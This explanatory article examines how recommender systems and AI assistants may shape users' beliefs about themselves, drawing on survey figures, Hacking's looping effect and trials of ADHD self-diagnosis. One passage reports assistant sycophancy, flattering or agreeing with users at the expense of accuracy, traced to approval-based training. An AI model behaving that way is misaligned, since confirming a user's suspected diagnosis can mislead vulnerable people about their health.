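# How AI recommenders and assistants change the way users understand themselves

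## The systems, the users and what can change in a person

Recommender systems and AI assistants respond to what people do or write, and can influence what people believe about themselves. A recommender system chooses and ranks the items a user sees, such as the next video in a feed, usually by predicting which ones the user will engage with. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a conversational AI system built on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Someone who watches several videos about anxiety, or asks an assistant why they keep falling out with friends, may change their self-conception, meaning their beliefs about their own traits, values and conditions. A condition is what a diagnosis refers to, such as depression. A person can have a condition without believing they do, or mistakenly believe they have one.

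Philosophers and psychologists studied how classification affects people, mostly in psychiatry, long before AI recommenders or assistants were common. Their best-known idea is philosopher Ian Hacking's looping effect, in which classifying people changes them and that change then alters the classification. Research on AI and the self is newer and more scattered. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, defines the self at its broadest as "an individual's internal concept of who they are". It covers recommender systems and conversational agents together, without treating them as equally capable.

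They also differ in how a classification reaches the user. An assistant can give a stated label, such as "this sounds like ADHD" (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). A recommender typically uses an unstated classification, which sorts people and shapes what they see without anyone telling them.

### How a recommender ranks items

A large video platform holds far more clips than anyone could watch, so its recommender usually works in two steps. A fast, rough model picks perhaps a few hundred candidates out of the whole catalogue. A slower one then estimates how this particular user would respond to each candidate: the chance that they watch to the end, share it, or swipe it away. The software multiplies each chance by a weight that the company's engineers have set, adds up the results and puts the clips in order of score. A much simplified version would be:

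score = P(finish) + 5 × P(share) − P(swipe away)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three estimates for a clip called "Five signs you have ADHD" are 0.50, 0.06 and 0.20, which give it a score of 0.60. A clip on how to take lecture notes, with estimates of 0.40, 0.01 and 0.30, scores 0.15 and appears lower in the feed. The ADHD clip's score doesn't depend on whether the clip is accurate or whether the viewer has ADHD. Real systems use many more predictions, and companies add other terms, for instance to keep a feed varied or to push down content that breaks their rules.

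The estimates come from behaviour. In a common design, the software stores each user and each clip as a long list of numbers, and it adjusts the lists until users who lingered on similar clips have similar lists. When a new user finishes two clips about distraction, their list becomes more like those of other people who finished them, and whatever those people watched next becomes a likely recommendation. The grouping works as a classification because it affects what the user sees, even though nobody at the company has to decide that the user is "the ADHD type" and there may be no such entry in any database.

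The recommender's record of what a user watches is hard for the user to correct. People finish a clip out of worry, out of curiosity or to pass the time, and the record looks the same in each case unless another signal distinguishes them. The record also depends on the recommender's earlier choices, since people can only react to what the feed offers them.

### How an assistant produces an answer

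The language model inside an assistant takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and at that stage it only continues documents. They then train it on example conversations so that it responds to questions, and after that on people's judgments of its answers.

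Raters' judgments strongly affect what an assistant tells people about themselves. In the standard method, raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The further one answer scores above another, the more likely a rater would be to prefer it. Developers then train the assistant further to give high-scoring answers. Some companies also use approval from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button.

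A user's approval is a decent measure of an answer's quality when the user can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who asks what is wrong with them often can't, and an answer that confirms their suspicion may please them more than one that questions it. This is one likely source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. There is no universal way to turn it off, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* on chatbots and mental health (November 2026). Users have to change their settings or prompts, and companies have to adjust the reward signals and the standing instructions included in every conversation.

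Assistants with memory can also use information from earlier conversations. The model itself usually keeps no record when a conversation ends, so the software around it saves short notes or searches old conversations, and places what it finds before the user's next question. A note might read "student, struggles to focus, thinks they may have ADHD". When the student asks for help with an essay plan the next week, the assistant gives one with very short steps and frequent breaks, and the student may not know why. An assistant can therefore also treat a user according to a classification it hasn't stated, even though it is able to state it.

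All of this applies to general-purpose assistants. Some companies sell chatbots specifically for mental health and say they train them on mental health data and therapeutic techniques. GAO found that, as of November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot of either kind for mental health care.

### A student who cannot concentrate

A hypothetical second-year university student is sleeping badly in the weeks before exams. They have two essays due, and after ten minutes of reading their attention drifts to their phone. In this example, the student has ordinary trouble concentrating. Clinicians define ADHD as a persistent pattern of inattention, or of hyperactivity and impulsivity, that starts in childhood and interferes with life in more than one setting, and this student had no such difficulty at school or at home.

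One evening the student watches a clip about ADHD to the end. The feed shows them a few more, which they also watch, and within three weeks clips about ADHD make up a large part of the feed. Many describe things that nearly everyone does, such as losing keys or putting off an email. The student then describes their difficulties to an assistant, in words they picked up from the videos, and asks whether they have ADHD. The assistant replies that what they describe is consistent with ADHD and that an assessment may be worthwhile.

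The reply is defensible, but it rests on the student's own account, which the feed has already shaped. The assistant can't check that account against school reports or childhood history unless the student supplies them. The people who made the videos offered a label to anyone watching, and the recommender selected the audience without describing the student. Only the assistant applied the label to this particular person. A different student, who has had undiagnosed ADHD since childhood, could go through the same sequence and be much better off for it.

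### Four things that can change

Saying that all this "changed" the student doesn't specify what changed. It could be the student's state, meaning how well their attention works and whether they have a condition. It could also be what they believe and tell others about that state, what they do, or how others treat them. These often change together, but each can change without the others.

A month of too little sleep can weaken the student's attention, so that they take in less of what they read without anyone noticing, including them. They still think of themselves as someone who concentrates well, spend the same hours in the library and get the same treatment from their tutors.

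A person's belief about themselves can change overnight while their attention and behaviour stay the same. The student watches the clips and concludes that they have ADHD, but tells no one. Their attention is no worse than it was last week, and they study as they did before. People's reports can also differ from their beliefs. A student might claim to have ADHD to get extra time in an exam without believing it, or sincerely believe it and hide it from their parents. Researchers mostly have only the reports to go on.

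Some of the clips recommend working in twenty-five-minute blocks with a timer. A student can change their conduct in this way because it seems sensible, without having a view on whether they have ADHD and without any change in how well they can concentrate. Others can also start treating the student differently without the student knowing. A tutor who glimpses an ADHD clip on the student's screen may begin to expect less of them. Companies and their software also count as others here, since the recommender starts to treat the student differently after the first finished clip, before the student has formed any opinion about whether they have ADHD.

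Keeping these apart matters because the same evidence can fit several of them. Suppose the student fills in a symptom questionnaire in September and again in December, and their answer to a question about difficulty concentrating goes from "sometimes" to "very often". Their attention may have got worse, or it may have stayed the same while they began to notice lapses they used to ignore, or to count as lapses what they would once have called boredom. Or they may just want a referral. The questionnaire alone can't distinguish these explanations, though an attention test or a log of pages read might help.

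The changes can also cause one another. A false belief can change a person's conduct, which can then change their state. For example, a student who wrongly comes to believe they have ADHD might stop attempting long books, get less practice at sustained reading and end the year with worse concentration than they would otherwise have had.

### How many people ask an assistant

Many people do something similar to what the student does. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 16% had sought information or advice about their mental health from an AI tool in the previous year. The closest figure to the student's case is the 11% who had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, though people can look up a condition without concluding that they have it. Use for mental health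 fell steeply with age, from 28% of adults under 30 to 8% of those aged 50 and over, and was about twice as common among the uninsured as among the insured. Of the people who had used AI in this way, 42% said they later followed up with a mental health professional, but this estimate is rough because the survey reached only 234 such users and has a margin of error of 8 percentage points either way for this group.

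The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported a larger figure, with 25% of US adults using chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms. The survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026 covered symptoms of any kind, physical or mental, and asked whether people ever do this, while KFF asked about the past year. KFF's figure for looking up physical symptoms and conditions is 27%, so the two organisations do not really disagree.

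Percentages also depend on which group is being measured. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had. Both figures exclude people who do not use AI, who make up a large share of the United States population. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) cites a June 2026 Pew report that 49% of US adults had ever used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. A third of half the population is about a sixth of the whole, which is roughly what KFF found.

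Estimates of chatbot use also depend on how often someone must use one to count as a user. In an earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, 7% of US adults said they used chatbots for health information often or extremely often. Adding those who did so sometimes brings the share above 20%, as Healthcare Dive reported. According to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*, 59% never did, which leaves up to 41% who did so at least occasionally.

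Young adults report some of the highest use. *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes a *JAMA Network Open* study that surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Of these, 34% had used chatbots for mental health support at some point, and 27% had done so in the past month. GAO's figure for mental health advice in 2025 is lower, at nearly one-fifth, but it covers ages 12 to 21. In the *JAMA Network Open* study, recent users were more likely than others to report substantial symptoms of depression and anxiety, but no more likely to seek professional help. The obvious explanation is that distress leads people to chatbots, but a single survey can't rule out that the conversations also changed how users felt or how they described their feelings.

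Figures on self-diagnosis tend to come from clinicians. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 39% of licensed US psychologists in the association's April 2026 survey had talked with patients who used AI to self-diagnose. The share of patients who do so could be far smaller. If every psychologist saw 30 patients, and each patient independently had about a 1.6% chance of bringing up an AI self-diagnosis, about 39% of psychologists would have met at least one such patient. But patients do not mention everything, and the survey misses people who never see a psychologist, as the association points out. The survey had 1,242 respondents, a completion rate of 6.3%, and psychologists who had had such conversations may have been more likely to respond.

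Other clinician surveys need even more care. Newton (2026), in *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, reported on a British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners, who had seen a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using AI for support. Without a starting level, we can't tell from that rise how many patients do so. The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) surveyed mental health professionals, but reports that more than 52% of "consumers" have used AI to self-diagnose mental health conditions. That figure is more than three times the share of US adults who told KFF that they had used AI for their mental health at all in the past year, so it is very unlikely to hold for the general public.

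## The looping effect and its critics

Hacking's looping effect is a theory of what accepting a label does to a person and whether the label itself changes once enough people have accepted it. Surveys that count the people who ask an assistant whether they have a condition can't show either of these things. Hacking, who worked on the theory from 1983, studied classifications from what he called the human sciences, in which he included psychiatry and much of clinical medicine. In *Kinds of People*, Hacking (2007) argued that research on a group such as "people with autism" changes the people in it, so the group changes as it is studied. Researchers in these fields usually treat such a group as fixed and assume they can describe it better as they learn more. Hacking used the phrase "making up people" for cases in which a new classification creates a way of being a person that did not exist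 before.

### The steps of a loop

A loop starts when experts name and describe a category. They or other people then sort individuals into it. Some of those individuals change because they learn about the category or because others treat them differently as a result of it. Eventually the description fits them badly enough that experts revise it, and the revised category can start the process again.

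Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, splits the looping effect into two arcs, one from the category to the people and one from the people back to the category. People can move away from a label as well as toward it. Someone whom social workers classify as a child abuser may reject the description and stop the behavior that led to it. A whole group may also take control of its classification, as gay people did. Doctors had treated homosexuality as a medical problem since the late nineteenth century, and after years of protest the American Psychiatric Association removed it from its list of disorders in 1973.

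For a time Hacking called categories like these interactive kinds, because their members can become aware of them and respond, whereas gold is the same whatever chemists call it. By 2007 he still thought that people and classifications interact, but he had given up the idea that the classifications for which this is true form a clearly defined class. The term is still useful for a category whose members respond to it, as long as nobody uses it to decide in advance which categories those are.

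### Multiple personality

Hacking's main example is multiple personality, a diagnosis for people who seem to have two or more separate personalities, called alters, that take control at different times. Cases were once rare. In the London Review of Books in 1992, Hacking described some nineteenth-century anecdotes, a flurry of cases in France after 1875 and a few longer American reports after 1900. A reviewer of his work in the same magazine, who had studied psychology in the 1970s, remembered a textbook that gave the rate as one person per million.

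A few sensational cases of multiple personality appeared around 1970, and a small number of psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association included it in its diagnostic manual in 1980. Hacking's book on the episode, *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), cites an estimate of six thousand diagnosed patients by 1986. Believers in the diagnosis came to teach that 5% of the population had the condition, 50,000 times the textbook rate. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and some patients had animal personalities and barked.

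A diagnosis could not have done this alone, and Hacking thought that philosophers, himself included, pay too much attention to names and the people named. *Making Up People* (London Review of Books, 2006) describes five interacting elements. In this case the classification was multiple personality, and the people were patients who were already unhappy and struggling to cope. The institutions included clinics, a professional society with annual meetings, weekend courses for therapists and afternoon talk shows. The knowledge, in Hacking's sense, was what experts taught and much of the public came to believe, above all that sexual abuse in early childhood causes the condition. He thought this theory crude, but a false belief can change people as much as a true one. The experts were the psychiatrists and therapists who produced such beliefs, vouched for them and used them in treatment.

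These elements reinforced one another. A patient might see someone on television describe their alters, then visit a therapist who had taken a weekend course and who encouraged the patient to look for more, since drawing out alters had become part of the treatment. Patients who had heard that abuse was the cause recovered memories of abuse, which seemed to confirm the theory. The changes in patients then altered the diagnosis, as psychiatrists added the growing number of alters to the standard symptoms. Psychiatrists changed the category again in 1994, when they renamed it dissociative identity disorder. According to Hacking, patients stopped having entirely distinct personalities after clinicians stopped expecting them.

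People who believe in the diagnosis of multiple personality say that there were always cases, which doctors missed until psychiatrists started to look for them, while sceptics say that there have never been any. Hacking came to regard this dispute as pointless. He preferred a more modest claim, which he thought both sides could accept: in 1955 people did not experience themselves as multiples or deal with family, employers and therapists as multiples, and by 1985 many did. Some had their own bars, and Hacking visited one in 1991, although he had once confidently predicted that such bars would never exist.

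The history supports this modest claim well, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the patients to change. More diagnoses could mean that more psychiatrists were looking. The rise in alters per patient is harder to explain that way, though patients may have learned to report more alters without a matching change in what they experienced. Hacking mentions a patient in Ontario who told her doctor that she had multiple personality. The doctor asked to see her health insurance card and said that he would treat only the person named on it. Hacking expected such a patient to turn out very differently from one whose therapist believed in the diagnosis. That is plausible, but no one tested it by randomly assigning patients to therapists who accepted or doubted the diagnosis.

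Hacking's second historical case is fugue, the subject of his book *Mad Travelers* (1998). In 1886 Albert Dadas, a gas worker from Bordeaux, entered hospital after a series of long, compulsive journeys he could barely remember. His doctor, Philippe Tissié, published the case the next year. Doctors elsewhere in France and then in other European countries reported similar travellers, and within about 25 years the diagnosis had largely disappeared. Hacking called fugue and multiple personality transient mental illnesses, meaning they exist only at certain times and places. Fugue is a weaker case of looping, because a diagnosis can go out of fashion without any change in how people behave. Men who wandered off in 1920 may have received a different diagnosis or none at all.

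### Autism and the people who changed its meaning

Critics can easily dismiss transient illnesses as not quite real, so Hacking also applied his theory to autism, which he thought almost certainly had biological causes. The psychiatrist Leo Kanner introduced the diagnosis of infantile autism in 1943. For the next thirty years it was narrowly defined and rarely made, and an early survey in Camberwell, London, found about 4.5 cases per 10,000 children.

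Some of the children with the diagnosis grew up to speak fluently and manage social life, while keeping some unusual traits. The best known is Temple Grandin, who influenced how American slaughterhouses handle animals. Such people did not fit the existing idea of autism, and experts widened it to include what they called high-functioning autism. Undiagnosed adults then recognised themselves in the new description. By 2006 US surveys were reporting 57 cases per 10,000 children, almost 13 times the Camberwell rate. Hacking attributed the rise partly to wider criteria and more alert schools and doctors, and left open whether autism itself had become more common.

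Ian Hacking thought it absurd to say that there were no autistic people before 1943, or no high-functioning ones before 1950. In his view, people had since become able to understand themselves as autistic and live accordingly.

Hacking counted the widening of the concept of autism as a looping effect, but whether it was one depends on why the first children diagnosed changed. If they would have learned to speak and socialise without the diagnosis, experts had only discovered how some autistic children develop, much as botanists might discover that a shrub grows into a tree. It would be a loop if the diagnosis helped cause the change, for instance by getting the children into behavioural therapy. The adults who later recognised themselves as autistic are a clearer case of the first arc, since they could not have seen themselves that way without the category.

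### When only the category changes

Experts also revise categories for reasons unrelated to changes in people. In 1903 American insurance organisations defined "overweight" as weighing more than the average insured person of the same age, height and sex. In 1998 the World Health Organization defined it as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) above 25. A change like this can make someone overweight even if their weight stays the same.

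Other categories spread without any official decision. A 2026 review in *JAMA Psychiatry* found "neurodivergent" in use for 24 diagnoses. The word came from autistic activists and is not itself a diagnosis. Its origin fits one of the processes Hacking described, in which people classified by experts try to take back control of the classification. The category may also be moving in his sense, with each new group of members changing what it means.

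But the number 24 can't establish that. There would be a loop if people with one diagnosis adopted the word, came to see their difficulties as differences rather than defects, and behaved differently as a result, and writers then changed their definitions to reflect this. But the count could also be 24 if different writers had each applied a fashionable word to the conditions they happened to study, even if nobody with any of the diagnoses had changed.

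To tell these apart, researchers would need dated examples of the word in use, to see whether its meaning broadened over time or was always vague. They would also need to know whether people with a given diagnosis adopted the word before or after experts applied it to them, and whether those people changed. Without such evidence, loose use is the simpler explanation, and "neurodivergent" is a poor example of a full loop. If the word can refer to any of 24 diagnoses, a person who hears it from an assistant also learns little about which difficulties someone has or what might help.

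### Testing the argument step by step

Hacking's examples are more convincing than some of the general conclusions he drew from them. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, reconstructs the general argument roughly as follows:

1. Reactivity: people are aware of how others classify them and change in response.
2. Feedback: scientific classifications change the experience and behaviour of the people they cover.
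3. Revision: experts must revise the classifications to accommodate these changes.
4. Instability: therefore, what the human sciences classify is inherently unstable.

Many people react to how they are classified, but not all do. An infant can't respond to a diagnosis, nor can an adult who never hears about it. Hacking saw this difficulty and said he also meant effects that pass through other people. Parents who learn that their child is autistic may treat the child differently, and women refugees who speak no English may take on the characteristics that officials expect of them. This addition makes the premise easier to defend, but it also means that awareness is only one of the ways a classification can change someone.

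Tsou accepts the feedback premise as obviously true, but it is hard to establish in a particular case. Şerife Tekin's *The Missing Self in Hacking's Looping Effects* (2014) shows this with an imagined patient, Karl, a 26-year-old doctoral student in music who begins to hear voices and see flames. A specialist diagnoses schizophrenia and prescribes medication. Karl stops teaching piano because people stare when he talks to himself. The drugs make him sleep too much and his hands shake, so he keeps them in his pockets. He reads that some people with schizophrenia neglect their hygiene and starts washing so much that it annoys his roommates. After seeing people with schizophrenia portrayed in the media as unable to hold a job, he considers leaving his course.

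Only the washing and the doubts about his career clearly come from what Karl has learned about the label. The illness and the treatment explain much of the rest, and they affect how he sees himself, as the label does. Comparing Karl before and after the diagnosis would therefore overstate the label's effect. Tekin also objects that Hacking has no account of the self, meaning an explanation of how people form beliefs about themselves and why a label changes those beliefs in one person and not in another. Hacking is also inconsistent about whether a loop requires awareness of the label, a changed self-conception and changed behaviour, or just one of these. He later added institutions and experts to the theory, but this does not provide the missing account of the self.

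Hacking could reply that he was writing about the history of classifications, and he did say that how people get made up is a question for psychology and sociology. That division is fair, but it leaves his theory unable to predict who will change or how. Trials of diagnostic information can isolate the effect of a label by giving it to some people and withholding it from others in the same state.

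The revision premise is the weakest. A person who learns they have HIV may feel stressed or ashamed and live differently, but doctors don't have to redefine HIV as a result. Tsou points out that a classification needs revising only if it changes a significant number of people in much the same way, and if that change matters to what the classification means. If a depression diagnosis makes some people withdraw, others join a support group and others feel relieved, all of them have changed, but psychiatrists have no new pattern to describe. Tsou thinks Hacking confused this common kind of feedback with the much rarer looping effect.

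Tsou reads Hacking as saying that revision is always necessary, since otherwise it wouldn't follow that the human sciences in general have moving targets. Some of Hacking's statements support this reading. But he also wrote that the social sciences "mostly" use interactive kinds, and he insisted that cases of making up people need not be alike. If Hacking meant only that some classifications loop, Tsou agrees with him, and gives hysteria and multiple personality as examples. This narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it requires researchers to show that a loop exists in each case.

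### Whether a stable core prevents looping

According to Tsou, classifications are most likely to remain stable when they pick out a biological kind, a group whose members share properties such as a gene or a physiological mechanism. Because of these shared properties, doctors can make reliable predictions about the group. For example, infants with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria benefit from a diet low in the amino acid phenylalanine, whatever their parents think of the label.

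The argument works well for phenylketonuria, HIV and Down syndrome, where doctors can test for the missing enzyme, the virus or the extra chromosome. Tsou extends it to schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, citing research on brain chemistry and genes, and admits that this is more controversial. Clinicians still diagnose both mainly from symptoms and history. It is reasonable to hypothesize that such disorders have a stable biological core, but nobody can yet use that core to check who belongs in the category.

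Depression falls somewhere in between. Tsou cites a 1983 World Health Organization study that found a common core of symptoms across cultures, including sadness, joylessness, anxiety and lack of energy. Other research found that patients in China more often complained of headaches and dizziness, and patients in Western countries more often of guilt. Tsou suggests that looping can produce local differences like these while the core stays the same. But the differences could have other causes, such as what patients think a doctor wants to hear. The WHO study also asked everyone the same standard questions, which makes a common core easier to find.

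Tsou and Hacking disagree less than the dispute suggests. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), Hacking allowed that "autism" might refer to an underlying pathology that is unaffected by being named, while the popular idea of autism interacts with autistic people. A stable condition would not give people a stable understanding of themselves, since they can be wrong about whether they have it.

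Instability may also be the wrong thing to look for. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) argues that feedback can stabilise a category as well as disrupt it, and that stabilisation also causes problems for researchers. If teachers expected children with a certain label to read badly, and made this true by giving them easier books, the description would stay accurate for decades. A researcher who found no change over time might then conclude that the label had no effect.

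### Whether people are a special case

Hacking also thought that looping separates kinds of people from natural kinds, groupings such as gold or tigers that philosophers take to exist in nature and to support reliable predictions. Rachel Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, accepts that feedback occurs but denies that it separates the two. Farmers breed from the animals they classify as best in show, and this changes how sheep and pigs look. Growers hide marijuana plants in attics because the law classifies the plant as illegal, which changes how the plants look.

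Cooper accepts the obvious reply that people, unlike pigs and plants, know about their classification, but adds that only bacteria are affected by antibiotics, and no one concludes that bacteria are not natural kinds. Hacking would need a further reason to think that being affected by ideas matters more. The speed of change is not such a reason, since bacteria also mutate quickly, and a rapidly changing kind would only be a less useful natural kind. Nor does dependence on ideas make a kind subjective. When fashions change, a beauty queen in an old photograph may look plump though nothing in the photograph has altered, whereas the behaviour of the patients with animal alters did change when they started barking.

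Hacking based another argument on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's account of intentional action. People act intentionally under some description. The same movements can be "cooking" and "getting in my flatmate's way", and I may intend only the cooking. Hacking inferred that new descriptions make new intentional actions possible, and so new kinds of person. Cooper replies by imagining a caveman, living before language, who bangs flints together to make a fire. He has no description of what he is doing, but he surely intends to do it. In her view, a few acts, such as marrying and promising, require words, but in most cases a new description at most causes people to do things they could have done anyway. Sophie Allen, in *Kinds Behaving Badly*, rejects this counterexample because she thinks intentional action requires classification, though not necessarily in words. The caveman may need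 some way of telling fires from other things, even if he has no name for them.

Khalidi's main example is the dog. Thousands of years ago people distinguished tamer wolves from wilder ones and, perhaps without planning to, bred from the tame ones. The animals' bodies and behaviour changed, and people had to introduce new categories, from the domestic dog to the golden retriever. Both arcs of the loop are present, even though the wolves did not understand how they were being classified. Hacking had considered similar cases and answered that when a vaccine destroys tuberculosis bacteria, the vaccine kills them, not the description of them. Khalidi responds that describing people does not change them by itself either. The term "multiple personality" changed nobody until therapists and others acted on it.

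Hacking's final response, in a footnote to his 2007 lecture, was that Cooper had not got to the root of the problem. He had come to think that neither natural kinds nor human kinds are defined well enough for anyone to say whether they are distinct. This meant conceding that looping can't mark the boundary he once wanted between them, but it doesn't undermine his case histories. Khalidi's point about awareness matters most in practice. If treating people according to a classification is enough to start a loop, then an unstated classification, such as a recommender's grouping of its users, could change people who never learn of it.

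### Half a loop and a full loop

In a full loop, a classification changes the people it is applied to, and the changes in those people then change the category. If only the people change, as with HIV, where the diagnosis changes people's lives but the definition stays the same, that is half a loop. The redefinition of "overweight" is not even half a loop by itself, because a committee can move a threshold without anyone having changed. Multiple personality is the best candidate for a full loop, although the evidence for what caused each change is historical rather than experimental.

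Anyone who applies this test has to say which category they mean. The official criteria for ADHD, the habits of clinicians who apply them and the popular idea of what ADHD looks like can change separately. Tsou counts both criteria and stereotypes as part of a classification's meaning, so a shift in the popular idea could complete a loop while the official criteria stayed the same. But a researcher would have to show that people with the label had caused that shift, since a few popular videos could also cause it.

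Suppose the student from the earlier example accepts the ADHD label and gives up on long books. If they would have kept reading without the label, then the label has changed the student, which is half of the loop. The loop is complete only if many students change in similar ways and psychiatrists or the public revise their idea of ADHD in response. Most research on labels can't detect a complete loop because it measures people and treats the category as fixed. Official categories also change slowly. The American Psychiatric Association published new editions of its manual in 1980, 1994 and 2013, with smaller revisions in between, so a study that follows people for a few weeks will usually end long before the criteria could change.

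## What a mental health label does to the person who accepts it

A person who accepts a mental health label may start to notice, feel and do different things. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for this, some of which change the person's condition and some of which change only how they describe it.

### How a label can change someone

A label can lead people to reinterpret ordinary behavior. A student who learns that losing things is a sign of ADHD may now count last week's missing keys as a symptom. They lose their keys no more often than before, but that lapse and each later one now seem to confirm the label.

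Expecting symptoms can also cause them. This is the nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect. Doctors know it best from drug treatment, where patients who expect side effects report more of them. Some of these patients blame a new pill for a headache they would have had anyway, but in other cases the expectation itself causes the headache.

People may also act on a label. Someone who believes they have an anxiety disorder might turn down a party or book an appointment with a therapist. If the label is wrong, a person who avoids parties because of it never finds out that they could have coped with one.

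A label can help people describe a difficulty they really have and find others who share it. A woman of forty who has struggled since primary school to finish what she starts may have put it down to laziness. If she has ADHD, the diagnosis gives her a better explanation and a treatment to try, and she can share experiences with others who have it.

### A half-hour workshop on ADHD

*Inform and do no harm* (Sandra, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in *Psychological Medicine*, gives the clearest recent evidence that learning about a condition can change what healthy people believe about themselves. The researchers recruited people aged 18 to 25 at the University of Toronto Scarborough, supposedly to rate the quality of health workshops. They excluded anyone who had a psychiatric or neurological diagnosis, took medication for their mental health, or scored 18 or more out of 24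 on a short ADHD questionnaire. The final sample was 215 people, 77% of them women.

Participants came in groups of 4 to 14, and the researchers randomly assigned each group to one of three half-hour workshops. In the ADHD workshop, participants heard a short talk on sleep habits, followed by statistics on ADHD in adults and a description of its symptoms and "hidden signs". They watched a video in which a well-known advocate talked about her own diagnosis. Then they wrote about whether they related to any of the symptoms and whether these might mean they had ADHD.

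Another set of groups got the same ADHD material, but with a ten-minute lesson on the nocebo effect instead of the talk on sleep habits. The presenter explained how negative expectations can lead healthy people to see normal experiences as signs of a disorder. In the writing exercise, these participants also considered what besides ADHD could explain their symptoms. The control groups learned about nightmares, sleep paralysis and lucid dreams.

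Participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before the workshop, right after it and a week later. The table gives the share who chose 3 or higher, which the researchers counted as high self-diagnosis.

| Workshop | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with nocebo lesson | 26% | 41% | 35% |
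| Sleep (control) | 29% | 27% | 30% |

Compared with the change in the control group, the ADHD workshop raised the share by 32 percentage points immediately and by 23 points a week later. The preprint of *Inform and do no harm* puts the standardised effect on self-diagnosis scores at 0.80 immediately after the workshop and 0.50 a week later. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so these effects are big for half an hour of information.

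They are smaller than some accounts suggest, though. A rating of 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so a person who went from disagreeing to being unsure counts as high. Dolan (2025), in *Learning about the “nocebo effect” prevents false ADHD self-diagnosis, study shows*, reported that 52% of the ADHD group still believed after a week that they likely had the condition, but that figure includes people who were undecided. The workshop clearly made participants more open to the idea that they had ADHD, but these shares don't show how many it convinced.

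A few of the new self-diagnoses may have been correct, because the researchers used a cut-off of 18 for being at risk of ADHD instead of the questionnaire's usual 14. They chose 18 because the questionnaire is more accurate above that score. But if undiagnosed ADHD explained the result, participants with more symptoms at the start should have changed their minds the most, and they did not. Most of the participants who moved toward the label were probably mistaken.

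After a week, however, the ADHD group reported no more symptoms than the controls on an 18-item scale, and no more memory lapses or distress. This counts against the idea that expectation quickly produces symptoms. It also counts slightly against reinterpretation, because people who had begun to count more of their everyday lapses as symptoms should have reported more symptoms. Perhaps they noticed the same lapses as before and only changed their minds about the cause. Sandra and colleagues caution that the scale may have been less sensitive because they had changed it to ask about the past seven days instead of the past six months.

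The trial therefore supports one link of Hacking's loop, from learning about a category to a changed self-conception. The evidence for that link is a changed answer to one question, which is less than even half of the loop usually involves. The trial gives no support to the link from self-conception to a changed state, and the researchers did not measure conduct, such as whether anyone sought an assessment. It also provides no evidence on whether the category changes in return. Participants applied the label to themselves, and nobody told them that they had ADHD, as a clinician or an assistant might.

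### What ten minutes on the nocebo effect did

Among people who also had the nocebo lesson, high self-diagnosis rose by 15 points straight after the workshop, half as much as without the lesson. A week later, 35% had high self-diagnosis, which was not statistically distinguishable from the control group's 30%. The researchers concluded that the lesson had eliminated false self-diagnosis by then, but that is too strong a conclusion from about 70 people in each condition. The 5-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, so some of the workshop's effect may well have remained.

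The trial also can't show which part of the intervention worked, because the same participants got both the lesson and the changed writing exercise. Someone who has just listed other explanations for their distraction will be less inclined to blame ADHD a few minutes later. The difference that remained after a week is more impressive.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the researchers screened out people who were likely to have ADHD. Sandra told Dolan that the lesson's message to young people is, in effect, "you might think that you have these, but you probably don't". This was good advice for the participants, but in an ordinary lecture hall it would be wrong for some of the audience and might put them off an assessment they need. A trial that included people with undiagnosed ADHD could measure both effects. Sandra also said that not all diagnoses are a sham and that people's distress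 is real.

### False results about one's own body and mind

Researchers can test the effect of expectation more directly by giving people made-up information about themselves. Gavriloff and colleagues did this in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018). Sixty-three people with insomnia wore a watch that seemed to measure their sleep. When they got up, the researchers gave them a good or bad result, assigned at random. That evening, people given the bad result reported less alert thinking (d = 0.79) and more sleepiness and fatigue (d = 0.55) than those given the good one, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations.

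The watch's feedback changed how tired participants felt, but the groups hardly differed on a computer test of vigilance (d = 0.12). With only 63 people, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on vigilance. The pattern is the reverse of the ADHD trial's, since here people's reports of their symptoms did change. The experiment also had no group that received neutral feedback or no feedback, so the good feedback may have helped as much as the bad feedback hurt. Mood and alertness did rise more during the morning among people who got the good feedback.

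In an earlier study, *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia* (Semler and Harvey, 2005), 22 people with insomnia received good or bad feedback about their sleep on three mornings in a row. They too fared worse during the day after bad feedback, although movement sensors showed no difference in how they had slept.

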